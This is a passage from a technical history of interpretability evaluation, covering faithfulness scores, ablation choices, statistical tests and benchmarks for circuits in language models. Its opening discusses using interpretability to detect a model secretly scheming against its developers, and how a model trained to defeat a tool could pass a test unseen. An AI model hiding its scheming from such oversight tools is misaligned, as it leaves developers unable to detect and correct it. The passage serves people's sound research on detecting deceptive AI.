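The most serious difficulty is in ruling out that a model is secretly scheming against its developers, which many people wanted interpretability to do. Testing a tool for this requires a model that schemes. If its builders may use only simple training methods, the scheming may be much easier to find than scheming that developed naturally. If they may use any method, they can train the model to defeat the tool, which might then fail the test although it would have caught a real schemer. Greenblatt also doubted that interpretability could rule out scheming. Even if a network were completely translated into a huge, locally readable program, dangerous interactions between its parts might go unnoticed, and he thought it unlikely that evidence from interpretability would ever shift his odds against scheming by more than a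 factor of ten. He thought it would be easier to show that a model is scheming, since a good tool might find an input that makes the model reveal it.

In 2026 Anthropic ran a downstream test of its own interpretability tools and got negative results. An AI agent read a tool's output and had to predict whether some feature of a prompt was causing a behaviour. The outputs nearly always described the feature and the behaviour, which were usually already visible in the transcript, but almost never indicated that one caused the other. Anthropic, which uses such tools in its published safety evaluations, cautioned that the task was only a proxy. Its researchers had found the right answers by altering the prompt and sampling from the model, and anyone with that access could do the same without the tool. This problem is likely to recur, because tasks with easily checked answers are often ones that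 don't require looking inside the model.

Nanda has since moved some way towards Redwood's position. In the talk *White-box Methods for AI Control*, Redwood's Joshua Clymer asked him whether his team had given up on sparse autoencoders, and he answered, "Basically." Nanda also wrote a post titled "Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI", which Shlegeris commented on in May 2025. When Rob Wiblin interviewed him in July 2025, Nanda no longer hoped to reverse engineer models completely. He regarded interpretability as one useful tool among many, and described the change as going from a low chance of an incredibly big deal to a high chance of a medium one.

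Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, reached a different conclusion. He wrote in a 2025 essay that several recent breakthroughs had convinced him interpretability was on the right track and had a real chance of success, though he worried that AI itself was advancing faster.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris still think it is worth studying what happens inside models. In the podcast, Greenblatt called for high-level research on how language models make decisions in pursuit of goals, using coarse tools such as patching large parts of a network or fine-tuning only some of its layers. He said people can learn how crows make decisions without understanding how a crow's neurons work.

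## Scoring circuits: the choice of ablation and metric, 2024 to 2026

Redwood stopped scoring explanations just as other researchers began to need scores more. Automated search could produce hundreds of candidate circuits for one behaviour, and researchers had to choose among them. By 2024, circuit papers commonly used a faithfulness score with the same form as Redwood's "loss recovered" metric. This score turned out to depend heavily on what the experimenter substitutes for the parts outside the circuit.

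### The normalised faithfulness score

Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, call a circuit faithful if corrupting every edge outside it leaves the model's performance on a task unchanged. They run GPT-2 small on a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and give every edge outside the circuit its activation from a corrupted prompt, "The key on the cabinet". They then calculate

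$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}$$

where $m$ is the performance with only the circuit intact, $b$ is the whole model's performance on clean prompts and $b'$ is its performance on corrupted ones. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use the same fraction with mean ablation. Their zero point is the "empty circuit", a model in which every node has its average value. With corrupted activations, the empty circuit is just the model running on the corrupted prompt, so the two versions differ only in the ablation.

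Loss recovered has the same form once its signs are reversed. The scrubbed loss replaces $m$, the model's ordinary loss replaces $b$ and the loss on shuffled answers replaces $b'$, but these losses do not measure the same things as the terms they replace.

| Term | Loss recovered | Normalised faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Result under test | Loss after every swap the hypothesis permits, including swaps inside the explained part | Performance after replacing only what lies outside the circuit |
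| 100% | The original model's loss | The original model's score on the task, often a logit difference |
| 0% | The original model's outputs, marked against shuffled answers | A model with every part replaced |

The difference in the first row matters most, because the newer test changes nothing inside the circuit and so cannot show that a claim about what a head computes is false.

The choice of zero point can also change the score a lot. Suppose a model must choose between "is" and "are", each of which is right half the time, and it always gives the right verb a probability of 90%. With only a certain circuit intact, that probability falls to 70% and the loss rises from 0.105 to 0.357.

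| What counts as 0% | The model's behaviour there | Loss | Circuit's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every part has its average value | Gives each verb 50% | 0.693 | 57% |
| Shuffled answers | Confident, but wrong half the time | 1.204 | 77% |
| Every part has its value from a prompt with the opposite number | Gives the wrong verb 90% | 2.303 | 89% |

The same circuit, with the same loss, scores 57%, 77% or 89%.

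The effect appears in the figures that Hanna and colleagues published for GPT-2 small. On prompts such as "Tirana, the capital of", the model favours the right country by an average of 6.12 logits, and on corrupted prompts it favours the wrong one by 6.72. A circuit with no preference between the two would score 6.72 / 12.84, or 52%. On IOI the corrupted figure is 0.03, so such a circuit would score about zero. The team looked for circuits that scored at least 85%, which means keeping 85% of the model's preference for the right answer on IOI but only 69% on the capitals task.

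Researchers also report a "loss recovered" for sparse autoencoders. They replace a layer's activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and score the resulting loss on a scale where 100% is the model's original loss and 0% is usually its loss when the activations are replaced with zeros. If the loss is 3.0 originally, 8.0 with zeros and 3.5 with the reconstruction, the autoencoder recovers 90%. The name and form match Redwood's score, but this procedure involves no hypothesis and no swaps between inputs, and its usual baseline is the ablation that Redwood argued against. No documented link shows that one score came from the other, and researchers could easily have arrived at them separately, since any measure that places a result between a floor and a ceiling has this form.

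Marks and colleagues treat an autoencoder's reconstruction error in a way that is closer to causal scrubbing. They write each activation as the reconstruction plus an error, just as causal scrubbing splits a component's output into an estimate and a residual, and they give the error its own node in the graph. A causal scrubbing test would take the residual from another input, whereas Marks and colleagues either keep the error nodes in the circuit or remove them. Removing the error nodes in the residual stream severely disrupted the model, so the features had missed something the model's computation depends on.

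With the errors included, 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance of Pythia-70M, a small language model, on subject-verb agreement. The team studied a circuit of 86 nodes so that people could label every node. Its faithfulness was 0.21, meaning it accounted for about a fifth of the behaviour.

Scores also vary with the size of circuit that a researcher allows. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for comparing circuit-finding methods, therefore combines faithfulness $f$ over many sizes, where $k$ is the share of the model's edges in circuit $C_k$:

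$$\text{CPR} = \int_0^1 f(C_k)\,dk \qquad\qquad \text{CMD} = \int_0^1 \lvert 1 - f(C_k)\rvert\,dk$$

A method has a high CPR (circuit performance ratio) if it finds circuits that do the task well, and a low CMD (circuit-model distance) if its circuits do the task about as well as the full model. A circuit that outperforms the full model therefore improves CPR but worsens CMD. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) recommends CPR for finding the parts that help performance and CMD for explaining everything the model does, including unwanted behaviour.

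According to *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025), CMD worsens when a method correctly identifies components that work against the right answer, because including them in the circuit lowers $f$. The inhibitory heads in the IOI circuit caused the same problem in 2022.

### One circuit, many scores

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* retested three published circuits, varying the details of the test. It first compared the methods of seven earlier studies and found that each differed from all the others in at least one respect. It then tried several variations of the test on the IOI circuit, for which Wang and colleagues had reported 87% faithfulness.

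| Choice | Original test | Variation | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What to replace | Whole heads | Single edges | Much higher |
| Replacement | Mean over sentences with three different names | Activation from one such sentence | Lower, though for edges the difference was not statistically significant |
| Token positions | Each head counts only at its stated positions | Positions ignored | Lower |
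| Order of averaging | Average the logit differences, then take the percentage | Take a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |
| Sentences used for the mean | About seven per template | More | Rises steadily with the number |

Some combinations gave scores above 100% and others below 0%. Wang and colleagues had described their circuit as edges between heads at particular positions, so testing edges at those positions best matches their claim. The median score on that test was well over 100%, which means that on a typical prompt the circuit favored the right name more strongly than GPT-2 small does.

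This result is hard to reconcile with that of Variengien, who scored the same circuit at 50% and 22% and partly blamed the move from whole heads to separate routes. A finer test should be harder to pass. Perhaps cutting edges also removed connections that lower the correct name's logit, as leaving the inhibitory heads out of a hypothesis would. The two experiments also differed in their ablations and their treatment of the MLPs, so the cause remains unclear.

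Averaging before or after computing the percentage gives different results because prompts vary so much. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 2.0 and 1.5. The averages are 2.25 and 1.75, so the circuit recovers 78%. On the individual prompts, it recovers 50% and 300%, which average to 175%. In the real data, a few prompts gave percentages in the tens of thousands. The authors concluded that the IOI circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts, and urged researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. Variengien had found the same unevenness.

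The second case was the docstring circuit, from the four-layer model that completes the documentation of Python functions. Its discoverers had tested whole heads by resampling. When the new study tested edges, the circuit did much better with mean ablation than with resampling, so the choice of ablation might have changed how much the discoverers trusted it. Restricting the circuit to its stated token positions also lowered its scores, which suggests that other positions are important to the circuit.

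In the third case, the language model Pythia-2.8B names whether an athlete plays football, basketball or baseball. Replacing all of the model's activations with averages reduces it to guessing, and it is right about a third of the time. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in another sport makes it name the wrong sport every time. The published circuit also scored 0% under that second test. Its discoverers wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact and did not claim to have the whole circuit, so this result does not refute them.

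Corrupting parts of a clean run and restoring parts of a corrupted one can also identify different components. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". One attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron combines the two words. When the model runs on random words, restoring only the neuron's clean output brings back "Prize", because that output already includes the information the head copied. The neuron therefore seems to be the whole circuit. Corrupting one part of the clean run at a time shows that the head, the neuron and both words are all necessary.

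### Which circuit is the right one?

Compiled transformers seem to avoid this problem, because their builders know the algorithm. The ACDC team had tested their method on two of them, and it recovered both circuits perfectly when it replaced activations with zeros but poorly when it used corrupted activations. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* explains why. One of the compiled models outputs, at each position, the proportion of tokens so far that are "x". An edge from the input to its attention head carries only the position of each token. Replacing this edge's activation with one from another text of the same length changes nothing, because the positions are the same, so the edge appears not to belong in the circuit. Setting the activation to zero removes the position information, which makes the edge appear essential.

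The ACDC team had defined the true circuit as the edges that matter under zero ablation, but searched for those edges with corrupted activations. When the later study used resampling both to define the true circuit and to search for it, ACDC and the two older pruning methods all recovered both circuits perfectly. The earlier failures are weak evidence about whether resampling suits compiled networks, because the definition and the search used different ablations.

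A circuit is therefore correct only relative to an ablation. For IOI, the study recommends zero ablation to researchers who want the circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation keeps the general signal for a name, so it isolates the choice between Mary and John.

The true circuit in a trained model is usually unknown, so researchers have often compared a new circuit with one found by hand. Hanna and colleagues tested whether overlap with the manual circuit predicts faithfulness. They used edge attribution patching, the fast gradient-based method, to build IOI circuits of increasing size. The smallest circuit that contained at least 90% of the manual circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%. For Greater-Than, the corresponding circuit had a faithfulness of 51%.

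A circuit can contain nearly all the right heads and still fail because one connection is missing. On subject-verb agreement, edge attribution patching often missed the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP, without which the rest of the circuit does not work. With fewer than 1,000 edges, its circuits were completely unfaithful. An improved version of the method found far more faithful circuits at about 250 edges, but those circuits overlapped less with the circuit from full activation patching.

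Overlap is also symmetrical and faithfulness is not, so one overlap score cannot predict how faithful each of two circuits is on the other's task. The team compared its circuit for naming a country from its capital with its circuit for naming a category ("diamonds, and other" → "gems"), which shared 58% of their combined nodes. On the capitals task, the category circuit reached 0.61 of the faithfulness of that task's own circuit. On the category task, the capitals circuit reached only 0.2. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a high correlation of 0.86, but pairs with almost no overlap or almost complete overlap are easy to predict, and researchers would want help with the moderate cases.

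These results weaken the evidence from ACDC's scores for IOI and Greater-Than, which measured overlap with manual circuits. Faithfulness is still not sufficient by itself. Hanna and colleagues warned that a faithful circuit can lack important parts, particularly those that lower performance, and that nobody has a test for completeness that takes little compute. Marks and colleagues use a simple version of such a test, in which they remove the circuit and check how much of the behaviour the rest of the model can still produce.

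### Optimal ablation

If every score depends on the ablation, one ablation might still have a better claim than the others. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, argue for replacing a component with whichever constant harms the model least. For a component $A$ and a dataset $D$, the constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big)\big]$$

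where $M_A(x,a)$ is the model's output on $x$ with the component fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal{L}$ measures its distance from the ordinary output $M(x)$. They find the constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" distinguishes two ways an ablation can harm a model's performance: deletion, which removes information the model needs, and spoofing, which inserts misleading information. Spoofing can make the model treat the input as a different one, or give it a combination of signals it never encountered in training. Resampling both deletes and spoofs. If it replaces a head's output for "Mary" with its output for "Alice", later layers lose the information about "Mary" and also receive a signal for "Alice". Only the harm from losing "Mary" measures what the head contributed.

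Optimal ablation always gives the smallest loss. Let $g(a)$ be the loss when the component has the constant value $a$. Resampling picks a random value, so its loss is an average of $g(a)$ over many values. An average can't be lower than the minimum, which is the loss under optimal ablation. If three equally likely replacements give losses of 0.1, 0.4 and 1.0, resampling gives a loss of 0.5 and the best constant gives 0.1 or less. Both methods remove all information about the input, so Li and Janson attribute the whole difference to spoofing.

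"Optimal Ablation for Interpretability" measured the loss from ablating each attention head and MLP in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. For the median component, the loss from optimal ablation was 11.1% of the loss from zero ablation, 33.0% of the loss from mean ablation and 17.7% of the loss from resampling. Its ranking of components was also the closest to the ranking from carefully matched counterfactual prompts, with a rank correlation of 0.907, compared with 0.828 for resampling.

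Optimal ablation also gave lower loss for whole circuits. With 1,000 edges kept, the best IOI circuit under optimal ablation had 88% less loss than the best one under resampling. The manual circuits for IOI and Greater-Than also came much closer to the best possible for their size than under any other ablation. Li and Janson count this in the method's favour, because people had chosen those circuits after careful study. This argument depends on the manual circuits being roughly right, which Hanna and colleagues and the ACDC team both questioned.

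Optimal ablation handles one of Redwood's objections to mean ablation well. If a head outputs +1 or −1 to a layer that squares it, replacing the output with its mean of 0 does damage, but replacing it with the best constant, 1 or −1, does none. Redwood's dropout example is harder, because setting module M2 to zero makes the network switch to its backup, M3, with almost no loss in performance. The best constant will do at least as well, so M2 looks unimportant. That is the correct answer to Li and Janson's question, which is how well the model could have performed without a component. But Redwood wanted to know whether the model's usual computation depends on M2, and it does.

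A single constant also cannot replace the swaps that distinguish causal scrubbing. To test whether a head detects repeated names, an experimenter has to swap activations among inputs that share that feature, whereas a constant removes the feature along with everything else. Li and Janson offer only an extension for components that classify their inputs.

### Size and dose

Two papers from 2026 question whether the damage from an ablation measures what the component contributed. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, studied image classifiers that combine attention blocks with Mamba blocks, which process image patches in sequence. Replacing a block's output with its mean adds a vector to the residual stream. As a control, they shuffled that vector's entries and added the result at the same place, which kept the magnitude of the change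 but removed its connection to what the block had computed.

On 50,000 images, the real and shuffled ablations did nearly the same damage to the smallest of the three MambaVision models. The 90% interval for the difference, averaged over the model's blocks, was −0.044 to +0.016 percentage points of accuracy. The test did detect a difference in DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, where removing a block did up to 4.2 points more damage than the shuffled control. But removing a MambaVision block lowered accuracy by only 0.34 points on average, which left little room for a difference. Relative to that damage, the content-dependent part was about as large as in Swin-T, another attention-only model.

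Resampling did not avoid the problem. It ranked the blocks almost exactly as mean ablation did, with a correlation of 0.96, and was significantly more damaging for seven of the twelve blocks and significantly milder for none. If a value has variance $\sigma^2$, its difference from another independent draw has variance $2\sigma^2$, so resampling moves the activation about $\sqrt{2}$ times as far as mean ablation does. If damage grows with the square of the distance, resampling should do about twice the damage. The medians from Li and Janson, 33.0% and 17.7%, roughly fit this, since they imply that resampling did about 1.9 times the damage in GPT-2 small. Resampling may therefore seem stricter partly because it moves activations farther.

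Kousar and Zia's results also support Redwood's decision to make all its swaps at once. Removing all six attention blocks from the smallest model together lowered its accuracy by 20.6 points, about seven times the sum of the losses from removing each block separately. With shuffled vectors of the same sizes and the same alignment with each other, the combined loss was only about 2.5 times the sum of the separate losses.

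Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, place the common ablations on one scale. They gave four language models, each with seven to nine billion parameters, statements to judge true or false, and paired each statement with one of the opposite kind. In every model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. For a neuron with activation $a(x)$ on a statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, they define the dose of a replacement value $v$ as

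$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x).$$

A dose of +1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 reverses it. Two invented pairs show what the usual ablations do on this scale.

| Replacement value | Dose if the activations are 3.0 and 1.0 | Dose if they are 2.1 and 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | −2 | −20 |
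| Dataset mean of 1.8 | −0.2 | −2 |
| Another input's value of 3.0 | +1 | +10 |

In the first column, the resampled value happens to equal the original, so the ablation does nothing. In the second, the same value raises the signal to ten times its normal strength. The effect on each prompt depends on the data, although the experimenter believes that each row is one procedure.

The scale also suggests that a backup component appears to help only because ablation removes what it was opposing. Earlier studies removed a component, saw others take over, and inferred that the others had switched on. Ahmad and colleagues found that many later components already push against the main neurons in the unaltered model, and that this push changes linearly with the dose. Of the 81 directions they tested, 68 responded linearly, and 52 of those opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three doses predicted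 the responses at other doses between +1 and −1 reasonably well. In the IOI circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach also responded linearly, and all seven opposed the signal.

If that is right, two ablations can give different results for the same circuit because they differ in dose and in how much opposition they release. Ahmad and colleagues established their rule for one kind of question at one position in the text, and for the IOI heads. The rule fails at doses beyond −1, which zero ablation often produces. Causal scrubbing narrows the range of doses for the parts a hypothesis explains, because the replacement must share the claimed feature, but the dose varies freely for the parts treated as irrelevant.

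### How far resampling spread

According to Kousar and Zia, causal scrubbing "made resample ablation a common alternative to mean ablation". The lists of earlier work in Li and Janson allow a rough check of this claim.

| Replacement | Studies listed | Earliest |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 8 | 2019 |
| Mean over the dataset | 6 | 2020 |
| Random input from the dataset | 5 | 2022 (causal scrubbing) |
| Matched counterfactual prompt | 11 | 2020 |

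The list supports part of the claim, though it is not exhaustive and a few studies appear in more than one row. Causal scrubbing is the earliest of the five entries for replacements drawn at random from the dataset, and the other four, including *The Hydra Effect*, date from 2023 and 2024. But most of the studies that insert real activations use a matched prompt, and that practice is older. Heimersheim and Nanda treat "resample ablation" as another name for activation patching in general, and the earliest study they list as using a variant of it dates from 2019.

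Causal scrubbing's clearest contribution was the argument that real activations keep a model closer to its normal operation. The ACDC team had already credited Redwood for it, and Heimersheim and Nanda cite Chan and colleagues alongside a 2021 paper by Hase, Xie and Bansal. Hanna and colleagues cite the warning against replacing activations with zeros, but add that averages seem a reasonable alternative and would probably give similar results. The tests on the IOI, docstring and sports circuits suggest otherwise.

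Researchers also kept using the older ablations. Marks and colleagues score their circuits with mean ablation, following Wang and colleagues, and use zero ablation to find important features when they have no matched prompt. Causal scrubbing helped make resampling one of the standard options, but the counts suggest that resampling never became the default.

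## Testing circuits against known answers and chance, 2024 to 2026

Whichever ablation researchers choose, a faithfulness score of 85% is hard to interpret unless they know how a random circuit of the same size and the correct circuit would score. From 2024, several groups built tests around these comparisons. Some treated a circuit as a hypothesis that data can reject, as Redwood had aimed to do in 2022. Others trained models to contain a mechanism chosen in advance, so they could check an explanation against a known answer.

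### Circuits as statistical hypotheses

*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, by Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (NeurIPS 2024), introduced tests for three properties a circuit should have. The circuit should do the task as well as the whole model, the rest of the model should be unable to do it, and the circuit should contain no unnecessary edges. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who had worked on both causal scrubbing and ACDC, was a co-author.

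The equivalence test compares the circuit $C$ with the model $M$ on each prompt. With $s$ for a score such as the logit difference, it takes

$$\Delta(x, y) = s(C(x), y) - s(M(x), y), \qquad H_0: \left|P(\Delta > 0) - \tfrac{1}{2}\right| \le \epsilon.$$

The null hypothesis $H_0$ is that the circuit and the model are about equally likely to outscore each other. The paper set $\epsilon$ to 0.1, so under $H_0$ the circuit outscores the model on 40% to 60% of prompts. The test counts how often the circuit scores higher, but ignores the size of the difference. A circuit whose logit difference is 0.01 below the model's on every prompt therefore fails, while one that is 3 logits too high on half the prompts and 3 too low on the other half passes. Researchers had found similar cancellations in causal scrubbing in 2023.

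For the independence test, the researchers remove the circuit and run the rest of the model. If the circuit contains everything the model uses for the task, the remainder's scores should be statistically independent of the full model's scores. To check this, they repeatedly shuffle the pairing between the two sets of scores. If the true pairing shows more dependence than nearly all the shuffled ones, the remainder still has information about the task.

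The minimality test looks for unnecessary edges by comparing each edge in a circuit with edges assumed to be useless. Shi and colleagues add a random path to the circuit, remove one of its new edges, and measure how much the score changes. They repeat this many times to estimate how large a change a useless edge typically causes. An edge of the original circuit counts as unnecessary if removing it has no more effect than that. Checking many edges makes a false alarm likely, so the test uses a stricter threshold for each one. For a circuit of 50 edges, a 5% error rate for the whole circuit means 0.1% for each edge.

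In all three tests, the null hypothesis is that the circuit is good, and the circuit passes if the test does not reject that hypothesis. Shi and colleagues regard a pass as strong evidence for the circuit, but the strength of the evidence depends on the number of prompts. Almost any circuit would pass a test with ten prompts, and a trivial flaw would make a circuit fail a test with a million. As with causal scrubbing, a pass does not show that the hypothesis is true.

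Two more flexible tests start from the opposite assumption, that the circuit is nothing special. The sufficiency test counts how often the candidate is more faithful than a randomly drawn circuit. To show at the usual 5% significance level that it beats more than 90% of random circuits, the candidate must beat at least 96 out of 100. The partial necessity test counts how often removing the candidate does more damage than removing a random circuit. Researchers can make either test harder by drawing larger random circuits. Those of the candidate's size are fairly easy to beat, but a much larger one may contain the whole candidate.

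The researchers tested six circuits. The two in compiled transformers fitted the three expectations well. The other four, from trained models, were the induction, docstring, IOI and Greater-Than circuits. None of these passed all three strict tests, though the induction circuit passed two and the docstring circuit passed minimality. All four were still far better than random parts of the network. Removing 20% of the edges from two of them had little effect on how closely they matched the model.

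These tests brought back something Redwood wanted, a stated hypothesis with a standard procedure for rejecting it. But the hypothesis specifies only which edges belong to the circuit, so a circuit can pass even if every description of what its heads do is wrong.

### Models with a known mechanism

The correct circuit in a compiled transformer is known, but the weights look little like those of a trained network. InterpBench, a 2024 collection of models that Garriga-Alonso also helped build, is a compromise. Its builders wrote a simple causal model for each task and trained a transformer to match it under interchange interventions, so that copying an internal value from one input's run to another's had the same effect in the transformer as in the causal model. They also trained the components outside the intended mechanism to have no influence on the output. The Stanford group had used interchange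 interventions to test whether an explanation fit a model, and InterpBench used them to train models to fit a chosen explanation.

Even when a mechanism is known, there is more than one way to write down its circuit. InterpBench runs its reference circuits as sets of nodes, while many discovery methods return edges. On one task, the reference graph lists 30 edges, but the benchmark's own evaluation keeps every outgoing connection of the same nodes, which gives 587. A discovery method that found exactly the 30 listed edges would match the reference graph perfectly but miss 95% of the circuit used in the evaluation.

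The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) extends the comparison to pretrained language models, on tasks that include IOI, arithmetic and multiple-choice questions. Nobody knows the true circuits for these tasks, so MIB compares methods by the faithfulness of their circuits, which its CPR and CMD scores average over circuit sizes. It also includes an InterpBench model whose true circuit is known. Methods that estimate each edge's effect from gradients, and methods that learn which edges to keep, did best.

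MIB's second track tests methods that locate a variable inside a network. A researcher might use such a method to claim that certain directions in a layer encode the position of the right answer in a list. MIB tests the claim by copying the activations along those directions from a run on one prompt into a run on another and checking whether the output changes as a causal model predicts. Distributed alignment search, a method from the Stanford group that uses the causal model to learn the directions, did best. Features from sparse autoencoders did no better than the network's ordinary neurons. This track is closer to causal scrubbing than the circuit track is, because it tests what a part of the network represents.

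### When the score prefers the worse circuit

Benchmarks like these rank methods by faithfulness, so their results depend on whether a higher score means a better circuit. Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* on pairs of circuits of equal size. They used ten InterpBench models and four published circuits (IOI, Greater-Than, docstring completion and acronyms).

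They measured faithfulness on 100 prompts as the KL divergence between the circuit's predictions and the model's, where lower divergence means a more faithful circuit. On 100 other prompts they measured agreement, the share on which the circuit gave the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, any valid later year counted. The agreement test always used resampling, replacing everything outside the circuit with activations from three other prompts in turn. A pair of circuits is misranked if the more faithful one has lower agreement.

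To rule out the influence of a search algorithm, the team made the circuits by altering the published or known ones. They removed between one edge and 75% of the edges at random and added the same number from elsewhere. With resampling, ranking by faithfulness put 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of altered circuits in the wrong order on the four published tasks, and 0.7% to 16.3% on the InterpBench tasks. Replacing activations with zeros instead of resampling them raised the rate on Greater-Than from 4.4% to 53.4%, no better than chance.

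They then compared the circuits that four discovery methods had produced for the published tasks. Edge-SP uses gradient descent to learn which edges to keep, and the other three appeared earlier.

| Method that found the circuits | Misranked pairs, resampling | Average agreement lost in those pairs | Misranked pairs, zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edge attribution patching | 15.9% | 1.82 points | 44.1% |
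| The same with integrated gradients | 24.4% | 1.10 points | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.87 points | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 1.96 points | 42.9% |

Changing the metric did not help. Across all four methods, KL divergence misranked 18.0% of pairs under resampling, logit difference 16.4%, and probability difference 17.6%.

Misrankings under resampling are usually less serious than their rates suggest. With 100 prompts and three replacements for each, one changed answer on a task like IOI moves agreement by a third of a point. A loss of 0.87 points is therefore fewer than three answers in 300, and the team set no minimum difference for a pair to count as misranked. Sampling noise probably explains some of these reversals. In the experiment with altered circuits, only 333 of the 2,879 reversals on the published tasks under resampling involved a loss of five points or more, compared with 10,607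 of 16,234 with zeros. Researchers who resample will sometimes choose the slightly worse of two good circuits, while those who use zeros can easily choose a much worse one.

A reversal can also happen without any fault in the intervention, because KL divergence and agreement measure different things. Suppose the model gives "Mary" 90% on one prompt and 55% on another. Circuit A gives 60% and 55%, so its top answer is Mary both times, and its average divergence is about 0.11. Circuit B gives 90% and 45%, so it gets the second answer wrong, but its average divergence is about 0.01. The faithfulness score ranks B higher and agreement ranks A higher, and B is not obviously the worse account of the model.

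Geng and colleagues proposed a different cause, context distortion. The parts inside a circuit still receive signals from outside it, and when an experimenter replaces those signals, the circuit runs under conditions that the model never created. A circuit may then score well because it tolerates the replacements, not because it resembles the original computation. To test this, the team chose 100 misranked pairs in which the reversal also held on new prompts and involved a loss of at least half a point. They restored the original signals to some of the excluded connections in both circuits, then checked whether the circuit with better agreement now scored higher on faithfulness.

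It did in 96 of the 100 pairs, including 49 of the 50 in which the reversal had occurred under resampling. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough, and the typical repair restored a single group. This supports the explanation, but less strongly than the 96% success rate might lead readers to think. The search could try up to 50 sets of connections for each pair, although a successful set also had to work on new prompts. The main experiment did not measure how often the same search could overturn a correct ranking. The team also acknowledged that restored signals may supply information that the circuit could not compute on its own.

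The 49 repairs under resampling are evidence against Redwood's hope that real activations would keep a model close to normal operation. Geng and colleagues point out that an activation can be natural in the prompt it came from and still disrupt the circuit in another prompt.

The agreement figures also help in judging whether published circuits are a good standard for comparison. The published docstring circuit agreed with its model on only 34% of new prompts, and three of the four discovery methods found circuits of the same size that did slightly better on average. The IOI circuit agreed on 99%, although Variengien had found that it kept at most half of the logit difference under the rules of causal scrubbing. The tests differed in several ways, but agreement is also a lenient measure, because a circuit can halve the logit difference on every prompt and still produce the right name every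 time.

### What a certificate guarantees

All these scores are estimates from a limited number of runs, and researchers often watch the estimate as runs accumulate and stop when it looks good. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers a guarantee that holds whenever they stop. The researcher states which inputs and interventions a claim covers, and the method computes an interval around the average score after every run. With at least 95% probability, all of these intervals contain the true average.

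In the simplest version, the interval after $n$ runs extends on either side of the measured average by

$$b_n = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta_n)}{2n}}, \qquad \delta_n = \frac{6\delta}{\pi^2 n^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the permitted chance of error, here 0.05. The values of $\delta_n$ over all possible $n$ add up to exactly $\delta$, so the method divides the permitted error among all the times that a researcher might look. After 2,000 runs the margin is 0.070. A researcher who had committed to 2,000 runs and looked only once could claim a margin of 0.030, so the freedom to stop early more than doubles the margin.

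A better version uses an imaginary gambler who bets against each possible value of the average. If a value is correct, the gambler has at most a 5% chance of ever multiplying the starting money by 20, so the method rules out any value against which the gambler does so. When scores vary little from run to run, the method rules out wrong values after fewer runs, and the interval narrows quickly. For the IOI circuits in the paper, this reduced the margin after 2,000 runs from 0.070 to about 0.005.

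The guarantee depends on several conditions.

- Every score lies between 0 and 1. If a score can go outside that range, the researcher has to clip it. Recoveries of 150% and 50% average 100%, but after clipping they average 75%.
- The inputs are independent random draws from the population that the claim covers.
- Researchers may concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, but they must decide how before seeing the next result and then reweight the scores. If they use one kind of intervention twice as often as stated, each of its results counts half.
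- The researcher picks the claim in advance. Anyone who tests many circuits and reports the best one needs a further correction.

The certificate also applies only to the stated interventions. Asiaee compressed one layer of a digit-recognition network from 512 units to 256 and compared it with the original while swapping units between images. When each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, the compressed network matched the original 99% of the time, and 64 runs were enough to certify a match of at least 90%. When the chance was 50%, it matched only 69% of the time.

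The IOI results show the limits of a certificate more clearly. Asiaee ran GPT-2 small on corrupted prompts and restored the normal activations of selected heads. Restoring 13 heads recovered 97.2% of the normal behaviour, and restoring just three name movers recovered 96.4%. Both sets were certified to recover at least 90% within about 110 runs. The certificates are correct, but the three name movers are not the whole mechanism, since the circuit that Wang and colleagues found for this task has 26 heads. Three heads can recover so much because restoring a late component also brings back the work of the earlier ones that feed it, as in the "Nobel Peace" example.

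Asiaee writes that the method estimates a quantity reliably but cannot establish that an abstraction captures the model's causal structure. The paper lists causal scrubbing among the techniques whose scores the method could certify, though none of the experiments uses causal scrubbing. The guarantee would fit it imperfectly. Each scrubbed run gives an independent score, as the guarantee requires, but loss has no upper limit. Clipping the loss would remove much of what Redwood measured on the bracket checker, where a few confident errors produced most of the loss. Certifying the scrubbed model's 82% accuracy would be straightforward and would establish how precise that figure is, but not what it means for the explanation.

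### How Anthropic checks attribution graphs

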